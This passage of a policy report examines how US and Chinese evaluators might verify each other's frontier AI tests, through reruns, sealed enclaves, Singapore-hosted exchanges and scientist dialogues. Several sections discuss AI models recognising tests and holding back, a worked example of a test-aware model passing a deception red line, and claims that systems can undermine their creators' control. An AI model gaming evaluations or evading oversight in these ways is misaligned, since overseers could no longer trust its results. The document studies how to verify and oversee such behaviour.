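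Each government also needs access to the models it has promised to test. Lee and Hedlin note that no federal law requires American companies to tell the government about dangerous capabilities, and that the accord the companies signed at the White House in September 2026 seems to leave most safety testing to them. CAISSI might therefore have to rely on a company's own test results and get the company's consent to pass them on. In China, the testing institute would need a ministry to order the company to cooperate.

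The two sides could reveal less about unreleased models by reporting only whether each model scored above or below an agreed threshold, such as solving half of the tasks. That would be enough to trigger a warning, but it would give the other side much less to check.

### What a rerun can catch

Suppose CAICT reports results on 200 tasks, but someone has recorded 20 of the model's successes as failures. After receiving the report, CAISSI picks 20 tasks at random and asks for reruns. Each rerun has a 90 percent chance of checking an honest result. The chance that all 20 do is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 percent, so CAISSI would expose at least one false result about 88 percent of the time. A government that expected such a check would be taking a large risk by falsifying a tenth of its results.

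Smaller frauds are harder to find. If only 4 of the 200 results were false, 20 reruns would expose one about a third of the time (1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.33), and those 4 might be the tasks that mattered most. Models' results also vary from one attempt to the next, so a single attempt that contradicts the report proves little, and both sides would need to repeat all ten attempts at a task. If the report listed no successes in ten attempts and the rerun produced nine, CAISI would have good grounds for complaint, but a change from four successes to six could easily be luck.

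The calculation also assumes that the reruns are honest. An institute that had falsified its report could rig the reruns too, by loading a weaker model. CAISSI would need an observer it trusted at the reruns, or equipment that could verify which model was being tested.

Even perfect reruns can't show whether a side tried hard to draw out its model's capabilities. Suppose CAICT gave its model a plain instruction and few tools, and the model solved 10 tasks when a determined team would have got it to solve 60. Every result in the report would be accurate, and every rerun would confirm it. The side with the weaker testers would understate its models' capabilities this way by accident, and a government that wanted its models to look safe could do it on purpose.

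The protocol can set a minimum effort, such as a fixed computing budget and a requirement to retrain the model so that it stops refusing. Each team could also first demonstrate its methods on an open-weight model, where the other side can check how much capability they elicit. That would expose gross negligence, but it wouldn't show that the team worked as hard on its own country's best model. Models also increasingly recognize tests and may hold back on their own. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that in a few months Chinese models went from almost never noticing a test to noticing nearly as often as American models.

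American testers would have one check that Chinese testers lack. Many Chinese developers eventually publish their weights, and once they do, CAISI could rerun CAICT's test on its own computers, with its own elicitation, and compare the checksum with the one CAICT had committed to. If the company had trained the model further before release, the checksums wouldn't match, but a large gap in the scores would still need explaining. CAICT could never do the same with a closed American model, so China would be trading reports that the United States could later audit for reports it had to take on trust.

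### Three approaches to verification

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., November 2026), by twelve Chinese and Western researchers, sets out how the two countries might verify frontier AI rather than rely on trust alone. It begins with how to turn a goal of AI governance into a concrete claim that someone can check. For example, "Our developers test for cyber danger" is too vague to check, but evidence could refute "The model with this checksum solved fewer than 20 of these 200 tasks in ten attempts each."

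A paper published by the Safe AI Forum, which organizes dialogues between Chinese and Western scientists, draws on lessons from past cooperation and describes three complementary approaches to verification: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based. According to the paper, the mechanisms "vary in maturity", and finding arrangements acceptable to both sides will take more research, more testing and the involvement of authorities and companies. Two of its authors, Saad Siddiqui and Sören Mindermann, also co-wrote the study by Bucknall and colleagues that rated verification research as one of the easier areas for rivals to cooperate on, so the two papers are not fully independent.

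Other work gives a sense of how far each approach has come.

Oversight relies on people, such as inspectors, auditors and employees who report wrongdoing. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that the EU, the United States and China all have domestic initiatives under which oversight bodies audit AI developers, and that these include self-reporting, which doesn't replace outside verification. Hardly any of this oversight takes place between rival countries, however, and inspections could expose sensitive information. Bucknall and colleagues warn that visitors to a data center could learn which chips it uses, what vulnerabilities those chips have and how the site protects itself.

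Mathematical proof can let one party run agreed code on its private data while the other confirms, without seeing the data, that the right code ran on the right data, as Lawfare explains. Dong's *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by a Tsinghua University research center, argues that cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing anything about a model's weights. The principle is sound, but producing such a proof has generally taken far more computing than the calculation it verifies, which makes a full test of a frontier model impractical. Proof that a model will always behave as specified is further off, and Bucknall and colleagues call the methods for it severely underdeveloped for language models.

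Infrastructure-based verification relies on chips and data centers, and testers have recently tried a form of it that is close to what a reciprocal test would need.

### A sealed test of a closed model

In November 2026 Google, three nonprofit groups and Singapore's institute reported a test in which the developer never saw the questions and the testers never saw the model. The test used a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that encrypts everything in its memory and can sign a statement identifying the software it is running (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026, *Double Blind Evals*). Even the computer's operator can't read the contents.

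In rough outline, one party started the enclave on an Nvidia H100 chip in Google's cloud. Both parties checked the signed statement to make sure the enclave held only software they had accepted, and the system was designed to run code only after both had approved it. Google then sent in the encrypted weights of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and the testers sent in their encrypted prompts. These prompts came from a reserve that MLCommons keeps and that no model had ever processed. Staff of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) decrypted and judged the answers. Singapore's institute ran a second test with its own private prompts about content that would be harmful in Singapore.

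Trask and colleagues put the extra computing at less than 5 percent and say legal agreements and code review are now the slow part. They report no scores because they were trying out the procedure. Each of them works for one of the five organizations involved, and no hostile party has yet published an attempt to break the set-up.

They acknowledge that the evaluator still had to trust Google in some respects. Part of the software that runs Gemini is secret, and rewriting it would have taken too much work, so AVERI accepted code that it couldn't fully inspect. A Google service also checked the enclave's signed statement. More generally, the guarantee fails if the chipmaker and the cloud company work together against a user.

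AVERI could accept those conditions, but a Chinese institute probably couldn't, because the chips came from Intel and Nvidia and the cloud from Google, and Washington can put pressure on all three. American testers would object just as strongly to a Huawei chip in a Chinese data center. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cautions that existing AI chips may not be secure enough against a well-resourced state, which is what each side would be guarding against. Experts from both countries could examine the hardware in advance, but close examination could teach a rival how to attack it.

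The enclave does help with two of the problems above. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a protocol that ties the checksums of the model, the test code and the task set to the result in a single signed record, so an institute couldn't report one model's score under another's name. The outside testers also supply the tasks, so a developer can't train its model to fail them. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) gives preventing such training as a main reason to keep tasks secret from developers.

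Elicitation is still difficult, because good testers read a model's failed attempts and adjust their instructions, and they can't do that if the enclave releases only a final score. AVERI's staff could read the answers, but an American company would be far less willing to let a Chinese institute read the answers of a model that had spent two hours hacking.

### Measuring each other's bombs in 1988

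Rival states have measured a more dangerous technology, nuclear weapons, at each other's test sites. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning underground nuclear tests above 150 kilotons, but they took 16 years to ratify it because they disagreed about how to verify it. Seismologists using instruments only outside the Soviet Union could estimate the size of a large explosion to within a factor of about 1.5, so a reading of 150 kilotons could come from a legal test of 100 kilotons or an illegal one of 225. The Reagan administration wanted to measure explosions at the test site instead.

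Scientists from American and Soviet weapons laboratories met in Geneva in 1987 to help break the diplomatic deadlock. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*, they settled on a pair of experiments, and the two foreign ministers signed the agreement in 1988. Each country would explode one bomb at its own test site, and both would measure the yield of each explosion on site. That summer the US Air Force flew 130,000 pounds of measuring equipment to the Soviet site at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, according to the center's *JVE at Nevada Test Site*. The American explosion, named Kearsarge, took place in Nevada on August 17, and the Soviet one followed in September.

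The American method used a cable in a hole near the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable as it spread, and the wave's speed showed how powerful the explosion was. Such cables could also have picked up signals revealing something about the bomb's design, so the treaty's new verification rules, signed in 1990, let the host install a device that blocked everything except the measurement the visitors needed. The treaty came into force that December.

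The experiment let the two governments test their measuring methods without accusing each other of anything. The host chose which bomb to explode, which did no harm because the purpose was to see whether the instruments agreed. AI evaluators could begin the same way with closed models that their developers have retired. A Chinese team would bring its harness and tasks to an American company's office, test a model two generations old alongside American testers, and compare the scores. An American team would do the same in Shanghai or Hangzhou. Each host would first inspect the visitors' software, just as Open Skies Treaty members may inspect the aircraft and sensors that other members fly over their territory.

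The comparison fails on elicitation, because a model's score depends heavily on the skill of its testers, while a bomb releases the same energy however skilled the people measuring it are. The 1988 experiment also measured a single number, for which the treaty set a limit. Washington and Beijing have no agreed limit on what a model may do, so a visiting team could verify only the accuracy of the host's own report.

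### The accusations of September 2026

Visits of this kind, already hard to arrange, became harder on September 8, 2026. Lim and Kok report that three American agencies, including the National Security Agency, formally accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models. The alleged method was distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on a stronger model's answers. The agencies said the companies had probably acted with "Chinese government awareness". China called the accusation "groundless".

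A tester looks much like a distiller to the company that runs the model, because both send many difficult questions and keep the answers. A test with 200 tasks and ten attempts at each yields only 2,000 transcripts, too few to train a general model. But those transcripts would show an expertly prompted model breaking into networks, and American companies try hard to keep ordinary customers from seeing that. If the US government believes that the Chinese government knew of the copying, it has little reason to treat CAICT, which belongs to a ministry, as separate from the Chinese companies.

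American officials might offer access with special restrictions on what Chinese testers could keep, but China denies the charge, and its government could appear to concede it by accepting such terms. George Chen of The Asia Group, an advisory firm, told Lim and Kok that the two governments might take up distillation at later meetings, once they had built some trust.

MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, had already argued in July for keeping access to American models off the agenda, together with export controls and open-source policy. They want a modest exchange of technical best practices that requires no negotiation. Reciprocal testing stays within that limit as long as the two sides only exchange reports. Watching the other side rerun a test requires some access to its model, and more convincing checks require more access.

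### Testing inside the laboratory

Several proposals would put testers inside or close to the companies, and they differ mainly in whose testers those would be.

Lee and Hedlin look to each government to make its own testing arrangements. In the version of their essay that Delo printed, they argue that the Chinese authorities will eventually have to designate internal safety-testing teams, secure enough computing power and test the most advanced models before release. Such teams would give China reliable results to report, but they would do little to persuade Americans, who would see Chinese officials vouching for companies those officials want to succeed.

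Dong favors replicable tests by third parties, backed by tamper-evident records of which model ran, what tools it used and what it did. In a reciprocal test, a checker could ask for the record of a particular attempt instead of rerunning the test. IFP, an American think tank, wants the government to use its dialogue with China to prepare verification measures and to write joint guidelines on managing rapid growth in AI capabilities. It also wants countries with AI institutes to build the technical capacity for verification together. The work could then begin among allies, where a failed experiment would do less harm.

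The arrangements can be compared by what they would catch and what a visitor could learn.

| Arrangement | False results | Weak elicitation | What the other side learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each side only sends reports | not caught | not caught | scores |
| Visitors watch random reruns | usually caught, if widespread | not caught | scores, some transcripts, the layout of the site |
| Visitors run their own tests | caught | partly caught, if the visitors are skilled | full transcripts, including successful attacks |
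| Visitors' tasks run in a sealed enclave | caught, if both sides trust the chips | partly caught | scores, plus answers if the developer agrees |

Only the last two arrangements address weak elicitation, and both depend on the visitors' skill. If a Chinese team spent a week testing an American model and found no more capability than the company had reported, Beijing would learn that either the report was fair or its own team was no better at elicitation. That would still be useful to a government worried mainly about being deceived.

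At present only the first arrangement looks feasible between Washington and Beijing. Chinese rules also give outside evaluators no continuing role inside a laboratory. Both governments might more readily admit testers from a third country. Singapore's institute has tested a closed American model with its own secret prompts and has worked with BAAI in Beijing on adversarial testing. It would still have to persuade a Chinese developer to load an unreleased model into an enclave, and persuade both governments that its staff could draw out a model's capabilities as fully as their own staff would.

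## Meetings hosted by third countries

A third country can bring both sides together by inviting them to a meeting, without having to persuade either government to trust its testers.

If CAISI invited CAICT to Maryland, officials in both capitals would have to approve and defend the visit, and the side that asked first might appear to need the other. When Singapore invites both, each accepts an invitation from a country it has good relations with. A meeting of many countries also falls outside the kind of limit Congress has placed on NASA, which covers only bilateral activity with China.

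Chinese and American citizens can both make short visits to Singapore without a visa, so neither government has to admit the other's testers. The host also chooses the guests and the subject. It can invite organizations on the US Entity List, which American officials would find awkward to do themselves, and it can leave out chips and export controls, where the two sides would mostly repeat their complaints.

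Participants remain bound by their own countries' laws when they meet in a third country. American export rules still cover what an American tells a Chinese engineer in Singapore, and Chinese law still bars a Chinese tester there from telling AISI about an undisclosed flaw in someone else's software.

### Singapore's scientific exchanges

Singapore belongs to the International Network, leads some of its joint tests, and has also tested models with BAAI in Beijing. On April 26, 2025, two months after the AI summit in Paris, Singapore's government held a scientific exchange on AI safety. Max Tegmark of MIT, who helped plan the exchange, told Euronews (2025) that the Paris summit had "left a misimpression that people don't agree about AI safety".

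The exchange led to a list of research priorities, which Song, Xue and colleagues (2025) published as *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. A committee of eight scientists, two of them from Tsinghua University, wrote the first draft. They drew on the International AI Safety Report, a review of research backed by 33 governments, and on priorities published by AISI, NIST and several companies. All participants received the draft, and the committee revised it several times in response to their comments. The committee sought broad agreement, so a point that either side strongly disputed was unlikely to stay in.

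A second exchange followed in May 2026, and Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) published the updated text as *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. More than 100 people attended each exchange.

| | April 2025 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Countries represented | 11 | 13 |
| Chinese institutes that test models | BAAI, Shanghai AI Laboratory | CAICT, Shanghai AI Laboratory |
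| Large Chinese companies | none listed | Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance, Huawei |
| US government evaluator | no one listed | no one listed |
| American developers | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, xAI | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft |
| Evaluators from other governments | Britain, France, Japan, South Korea, the EU | Britain, Japan, South Korea, the EU |

China's role grew between the two meetings. Five of the 14 members of the 2026 steering committee came from Chinese institutions. They included Xue Lan and Andrew Yao, leading figures in CnAISDA, though no contributor gave CnAISDA as an affiliation. One of the three lead writers came from Concordia AI, the Chinese research group. But DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, whose models Western institutes test most, are not listed.

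A bigger gap is that the contributor lists identify no one from CAISI, the US government's evaluator. A few contributors list no employer, so someone from CAISI may have taken part, and the lists don't show whether Singapore invited the center. According to the published record, the exchange let CAICT's staff meet government testers from Britain, Japan and South Korea, and private American testers such as Palisade Research.

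### Which evaluation research the two texts name

The 2025 text sets out seven areas of risk assessment:

- audits and benchmarks, including how to keep developers from gaming them;
- effects on society, partly through uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without a model's help;
- secure infrastructure that hides the model from its testers and the tests from its developer;
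- safety procedures within companies, such as whether a worrying result reaches senior managers;
- metrology, the science of measurement, because current tests often lack standardization and repeatability;
- dangerous capabilities, and how inclined a model is to use them;
- loss of control over AI systems.

Metrology is the area closest to shared evaluation practice. Song and colleagues think better measurement would make comparisons between AI systems more reliable and reduce the need for large safety margins.

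The Consensus also distinguishes two kinds of information about dangerous capabilities. A country may want to tell others that a new system could help criminals, so that they can prepare. But methods for eliciting more dangerous capabilities "could be sensitive to share". Bucknall and colleagues reached a similar conclusion, but the two works aren't independent, because the Consensus cites their study and Sören Mindermann worked on both.

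The 2026 text has no separate section on metrology and gives more space to models that recognize tests. For example, when Apollo Research, a private evaluator, tested Anthropic's Claude 4.6, the model mentioned so often that it might be in a test that Apollo concluded the results weren't reliable evidence of its real behavior. Bengio and colleagues also point out that the worst behavior found in a test is only a lower bound on what the model could do.

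On self-replication, the 2026 text is closer to AISI's view than to that of Fudan University researchers, who announced in 2024 that AI had crossed a red line. Bengio and colleagues cite both teams' experiments as early evidence about particular skills, and say that current models still couldn't cause a full loss of control. Pan Xudong, who led the Fudan study, and a member of AISI's staff are both among the contributors, but the text doesn't show whether they discussed the question or the writers settled the wording themselves.

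### Methods or only statements?

Most of the Consensus is a list of topics, and agreeing that a topic deserves research doesn't commit anyone to a method. The 2026 text has one passage about method, a list of what evaluators should document: the version of the system, the test environment, the task, the elicitation procedure, the criteria for success, and the assumptions that connect the results to a real risk. This list is close to the disclosures the Canadian institute recommended in July. CAICT's staff contributed to the text, but it isn't binding, and the list doesn't specifically include the number of attempts.

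Singapore's red-teaming challenges are better evidence that a host can pass on a method. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, ran the first in late 2024 with Humane Intelligence, an American nonprofit. China was one of the nine Asian countries taking part. According to IMDA, experts from each country first met in online workshops to define how stereotypes about social groups appear in their own societies. IMDA reports that they began attacking four language models on November 5 and found more than 1,000 prompts that produced biased answers. Singapore AISI says that initiatives like this support the International Network's testing, so Chinese experts may have contributed indirectly to the network's work even though China hasn't joined it.

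Testers from 14 Asia-Pacific countries took part in the 2026 challenge. IMDA (2026) lists Concordia AI as the Chinese partner. The testers examined whole applications, partly for leaks of private data. According to GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk*, one finding was that a model's tendency to help can be a security weakness. IMDA also found signs that attackers could get past safeguards more easily in some regional languages. It planned to publish the full results later in the year.

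"Safety" means different things in Chinese and Western documents. The workshops show one way to handle this, which is to have each country's experts define what counts as harm in their own country. However, this makes scores for different countries hard to compare. If a model does worse on Chinese stereotypes than on Vietnamese ones, the Chinese testers may have been more inventive or may have defined stereotypes more broadly.

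The challenges don't show that a host could do the same for cyberattacks, because findings about stereotypes are of little use to a rival and Concordia AI is a private group with no access to unreleased Chinese models. Singapore's institute has also not publicly reported running a test with CAICT.

### Tan Kiat How's proposal

The Straits Times' *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting* (2026) reports on a September 24 speech by Tan Kiat How, a senior minister of state in Singapore's digital ministry. He spoke at a forum held by Business China, a nonprofit that promotes ties between Singapore and China.

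Tan argued that countries can regulate AI differently if they agree on a few practical matters. Tan said they need credible evaluations and more consistency in what those evaluations measure, especially for models that could act on their own or help with cyberattacks or biological research. They should agree on which test results call for extra safeguards, such as restricting access to a dangerous ability. They should also report incidents to one another and keep communication channels open "even when competition is intense".

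This is close to what Washington and Beijing said they wanted from their own talks that autumn, so Singapore was offering something both had reason to accept. The second point is the hardest, because a threshold is of little use until both sides count attempts the same way. Tan reportedly did not name an office or test through which countries could start.

Ant International, which grew out of the Chinese company Ant Group, is working in Singapore with its rivals Mastercard and Visa, and with the country's central bank, on common ways to identify AI agents that make payments. All three companies profit if agents can pay across their networks, but evaluators have no comparable commercial reason to agree on technical conventions.

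At the same forum, Singapore's chief AI officer, He Ruimin, said that criminals using capable models are a more pressing danger today than models that escape control. If Singapore chose testing topics on that basis, it would start with misuse, where Guest and Williams think sharing methods is riskier.

### Summits, the United Nations and France

Other hosts have also invited Chinese participants, but their meetings have produced less technical work. Concordia AI was one of ten university and civil society organizations invited to the Seoul summit in May 2024. According to Concordia AI, one session included displays of work by the existing safety institutes and a discussion of cooperation on testing.

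The summits' most useful technical product is probably the International AI Safety Report, which Britain commissioned at Bletchley Park in 2023. China nominated Zeng Yi to its advisory panel, and the Singapore Consensus builds on the report. The report reviews published research, so it can note that two tests disagree, but it does no new testing to resolve the disagreement.

France issued a joint declaration on AI with China in May 2024, during a visit by Xi, and hosted the Paris summit the following February, where CnAISDA made its debut. French and Chinese testers don't appear to have compared protocols there. China signed the summit's closing statement, but the United States and Britain refused. Singapore avoided such a split between governments by asking scientists to endorse its text instead, and the 2025 contributors gave their views as individuals.

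The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel and an annual dialogue on AI governance in August 2025. The panel's 40 members serve in a personal capacity, and no country may have more than two. The members, whom the Assembly appointed in February 2026, include two Chinese and two American scientists. They write a yearly summary of existing research on civilian uses of AI for the dialogue. Chinese officials want the UN to be the main channel for governing AI, so China will probably take part. But the panel doesn't test models, and the United States opposed its appointment, so it is a poor place for evaluators to agree on a protocol.

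Private groups also convene scientists from both countries, and they can meet without any government having to act as host.

### Pressure on the host

Singapore depends on both the United States and China, so either could put pressure on it. On November 16, 2026, the US Commerce Department issued a rule requiring licenses to ship advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. The department said these countries presented "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion", meaning the chips might end up serving China. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if they meet reporting requirements, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The department could also restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion.

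The next day Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said that Singapore doesn't enforce other countries' export controls but could help American officials check how companies there use the chips. It had done so once before, in June 2025, according to The Straits Times' *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*. According to the newspaper's *US sees Singapore as setting the standard for AI data centres*, Jacob Helberg, an American under secretary of state, said two weeks later that Washington wanted Singapore to "shape the standard for trusted AI data centres" and that trustworthy buyers would keep their access.

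The dispute showed how much Singapore has to lose, although it wasn't about testing and there is no report that Washington has asked Singapore to stop inviting Chinese scientists. CNA's *Singapore seeks to ensure 'trusted access' to AI infrastructure under US restrictions* reports that about 6,000 American companies operate there, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have recently announced new activities. Singapore would find it hard to refuse an American request to leave CAICT off a guest list, and outsiders might never hear of it.

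The rule could also affect tests that Singapore hosts. It requires a license to supply chips to any data center that gives Chinese companies more computing power than about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips provide. Loading Kimi K3 takes at least 15 H200s, or 2 percent of that limit, so one joint test would use little of it. Buying new chips in Singapore is harder. The telecoms company Singtel runs a computing service used mainly by public agencies and researchers, and Singapore's institute might run a sensitive test on a service like this. The Business Times' *US chip curbs could give American data centre operators an edge* explains that Singtel can't claim the exemption that American operators can.

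A Singaporean operator would therefore need the US government's permission to expand, while an American cloud company in the same building might not. If this led the institute to use American clouds, Chinese developers would have more reason to withhold their unreleased models from it.

Beijing can also put pressure on Singapore, whose largest partner in goods trade is China. In November 2016 Hong Kong customs seized nine armored vehicles that Singapore's army was shipping home from exercises in Taiwan, and kept them for two months. Many observers took this as a warning from Beijing. Beijing could disrupt a meeting of testers more easily, by telling CAICT's staff not to attend.

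### What a host might carry between rivals

Singapore's institute learns things from American companies that those companies wouldn't tell a Chinese institute. It has tested a closed Google model with its own secret questions. IMDA has also agreed to exchange research findings on AI safety with Microsoft, and they plan a white paper on how governments can get access to frontier models for testing. According to TechNode Global, the two may share the information they exchange with "relevant ecosystem partners where appropriate". Nothing suggests that a Chinese group would count as such a partner, but IMDA also works with Concordia AI.

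Intelligence services deal with this problem through originator control, under which whoever receives a document needs the sender's consent to pass it on. Singapore could promise to follow the same rule with AISI, CAICT and the companies. This would protect reports better than skills, because a tester who has learned how to defeat an American model's safeguards would still have that knowledge when running a workshop with Chinese colleagues. If American companies thought knowledge was likely to spread this way, they would tell Singapore less, so its institute has a strong reason to be careful.

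A host could also deliberately pass information between participants. Suppose CAISI and CAICT each sent Singapore a score for their country's newest model, and Singapore told both only whether at least one model had exceeded an agreed danger level. With only two participants, this would not keep the results anonymous. If CAICT knew that the Chinese model was below the level, it could infer from a "yes" that the American model had exceeded it. Including ten developers from several countries would hide individual results better.

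Telling each side whose score was higher would reveal even more if Singapore allowed repeated submissions, because CAICT could work out the other side's score by sending invented ones. It could start with 50, then send 25 or 75 depending on the answer, and keep halving the range. Seven answers can distinguish 128 possibilities, enough to find any whole-number score from 0 to 100. Singapore could prevent this by accepting only one score per model, but it still couldn't tell whether that score was honest without seeing the test records, which neither side would want to hand over.

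## Scientist-led dialogues and nongovernmental intermediaries

Chinese and Western scientists have also met to discuss AI risk without a government host. They publish their conclusions and don't exchange models or tasks, so a rival can learn little from the meetings. It is harder to tell whether the meetings change how anyone tests a model.

In a track 2 dialogue, all the participants are private experts. In track 1.5, officials also attend in a private capacity, so they can try out an idea without committing their governments to it. The distinction is less clear when Chinese institutes take part. A tester from CAICT may attend as an individual, but CAICT belongs to the industry ministry, and Western participants can assume that the ministry will hear about the meeting.

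Dialogues are meetings, and intermediaries are organizations that keep working between meetings by translating documents, introducing people and sometimes testing models.

### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

Four computer scientists started the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) in October 2023: Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University. The Safe AI Forum, an American nonprofit, organizes the series with local partners. Participants typically discuss one subject, sign a joint statement and present it to policymakers. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* covers the first four meetings, and Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) covers the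 fifth.

| Meeting | Subject | What the signatories wanted from testing |
|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, near Oxford, October 2023 | unacceptable risks from advanced AI | independent audits of leading developers |
| Beijing, March 2024 | red lines for AI | developers show that their models stay within the lines |
| Venice, September 2024 | AI safety as a global public good | proof of safety for domestic authorities, research on verification |
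| Shanghai, July 2025 | models that deceive people | tests and monitoring before and after release, an international body for standards |
| London, April 2026 | cyberattacks and biological misuse | national testing capacity, legally required tests before release |

The red lines from Beijing say that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without human control, seek power, deceive its creators, help people build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. In Venice the scientists turned to enforcement. Under the plan in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, developers would have to show their own governments that their systems won't cross the red lines, and countries could refuse market access to those that break global standards.

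The signatories in London predicted that people with minimal resources would gain some state-level hacking abilities within a year. They wanted governments and developers to agree on thresholds that trigger testing before release and, if necessary, a delay, all backed by a legal agreement. They proposed levels of oversight for biology like those for laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens, with authorities getting early access to the riskiest systems. They left others to define the thresholds and tests.

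The English and Chinese versions of the London statement differ in ways that matter to evaluators. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) prints both. The English version calls on leading AI countries to build "domestic capacity" to test models. For "domestic," the Chinese version uses *zizhu*, which also means "independent" and often appears in Chinese policy on relying less on foreign technology.

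The English and Chinese versions of a footnote on "non-state actors" differ more. The English definition includes criminal groups and other non-governmental entities, while the Chinese one covers actors without government authorization. A private hacking firm working for a government would probably count under the English definition but not the Chinese one. Governments using these definitions for an incident channel could disagree about whether they had to report an attack by such a firm.

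### The Shanghai statement, from discussion to test

The 2025 dialogue took place in Shanghai from July 22 to 25, just before the World AI Conference. The Safe AI Forum hosted it with the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, which Yao heads, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory.

The participants discussed evidence that AI models deceive people and how to prevent this deception. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) describes their statement as more urgent than the earlier ones, which had treated such risks mostly as a future problem. The participants wrote that "some AI systems today already demonstrate the capability and propensity" to undermine their creators' control.

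They made three requests:

1. Governments should require developers to run rigorous safety tests, attack their own models to find weaknesses, and monitor them before and after release.
2. Countries should agree on red lines that others can verify, with an international body to coordinate standards and verification.
3. Researchers should develop systems that are safe by design.

The scientists then presented the statement to senior Chinese officials and technology executives, according to IDAIS. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai hosts AI leaders ahead of WAIC* (2025) confirms that Chen Jining, the city's party secretary and a Politburo member, met Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and one of the signatories, on July 24. Concordia AI notes that the official accounts of Hinton's meetings don't specify which risks he and the officials discussed.

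Thirty-two people signed, about half of them from Chinese organizations. They included two people from CAICT, two from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and Pan Xudong, who led Fudan University's study of self-replication. The Chinese testers had few direct counterparts among the signatories because nobody from the British, American or Singaporean institutes signed, although the head of Singapore's institute had signed in Beijing and Venice.

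An evaluator trying to enforce a red line on deception would have to deal with models that recognize tests. Chow writes that Neo Research, a private laboratory in Singapore, gave Chinese models an Anthropic test that places a model in fictional scenarios where its goals or continued operation are under threat. DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was probably fictional. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus scored nearly 80 percent for noticing that it was being tested.

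Suppose a red line allows a model to misbehave in at most 15 of 100 scenarios:

| | Scenarios the model recognizes as tests | Misbehavior in those | Misbehavior in the rest | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 0 | 10 of 20 | 10 | passes |
| Model B | 40 | 0 | 30 of 60 | 30 | fails |

Both models misbehave half the time when they don't suspect a test, but the one that is better at spotting tests passes. Evaluators could count only the scenarios that the model did not recognize as tests, but they would need a way to identify those, and a model may not write down its suspicions. If American and Chinese evaluators handled this differently, they could disagree about whether the same model had crossed the line. Governments have not created the international body that the scientists wanted to settle such questions.

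### Three organizations that connect the two sides

The Safe AI Forum began in 2023 as a project of FAR.AI, an American nonprofit that researches AI safety, and had become independent by May 2025, according to *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025). It organizes the IDAIS meetings and keeps in touch with the participants. Its chief executive, Fynn Heide, led a delegation to Tsinghua in March 2026, a month before the London meeting. It also does research, including a November 2026 paper on verification written with Chinese co-authors.

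At least some of the Forum's funding comes from American philanthropy. The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists grants of $300,000 in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026 for the dialogues.

The work of Beijing-based Concordia AI includes a newsletter that explains Chinese AI policy to English-language readers. It reported that Huo Fupeng, who directs a center under China's planning agency, told the 2025 World AI Conference that several institutions had founded CnAISDA "with the support of the government". According to Concordia AI, no official had publicly confirmed this before. Huo's statement fits Singer and colleagues' guess that the planning agency backs CnAISDA.

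Concordia AI also hosts discussions between researchers. It reported that at its forum during an earlier World AI Conference, Dawn Song of Berkeley joined a discussion with Shao Jing, who leads work on large-model safety at the Shanghai AI Laboratory.

Concordia AI also tests models. It wrote a framework for managing severe AI risks with the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and its staff contributed to the laboratory's tests of 18 models. In late 2025 it launched a platform that monitors frontier models from China and the West for risks such as cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control. Evaluators in China and the West can use the platform's reports without asking a government. But a small team that tests dozens of models can't spend much time eliciting each one's full capabilities, so the results probably understate what the models can do.

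Concordia AI describes itself as a social enterprise, a business with a public purpose. Less is publicly known about its sources of income than about the Safe AI Forum's.

Some track 2 series are older and cover much more than AI safety. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, a New York nonprofit, and the China-U.S. Green Fund held the eighth round of their dialogue on the digital economy in Beijing in October 2025. The committee's *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025) describes off-the-record talks among former officials, academics, think tank experts and people from industry on subjects including semiconductors.

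This series is less useful than a meeting of evaluators for comparing tests, but the former officials who take part know how their own governments work. They could tell an American evaluator which Chinese ministry would have to approve an exchange. After eight rounds, some of them presumably know each other well enough to ask awkward questions.

### The International AI Safety Report

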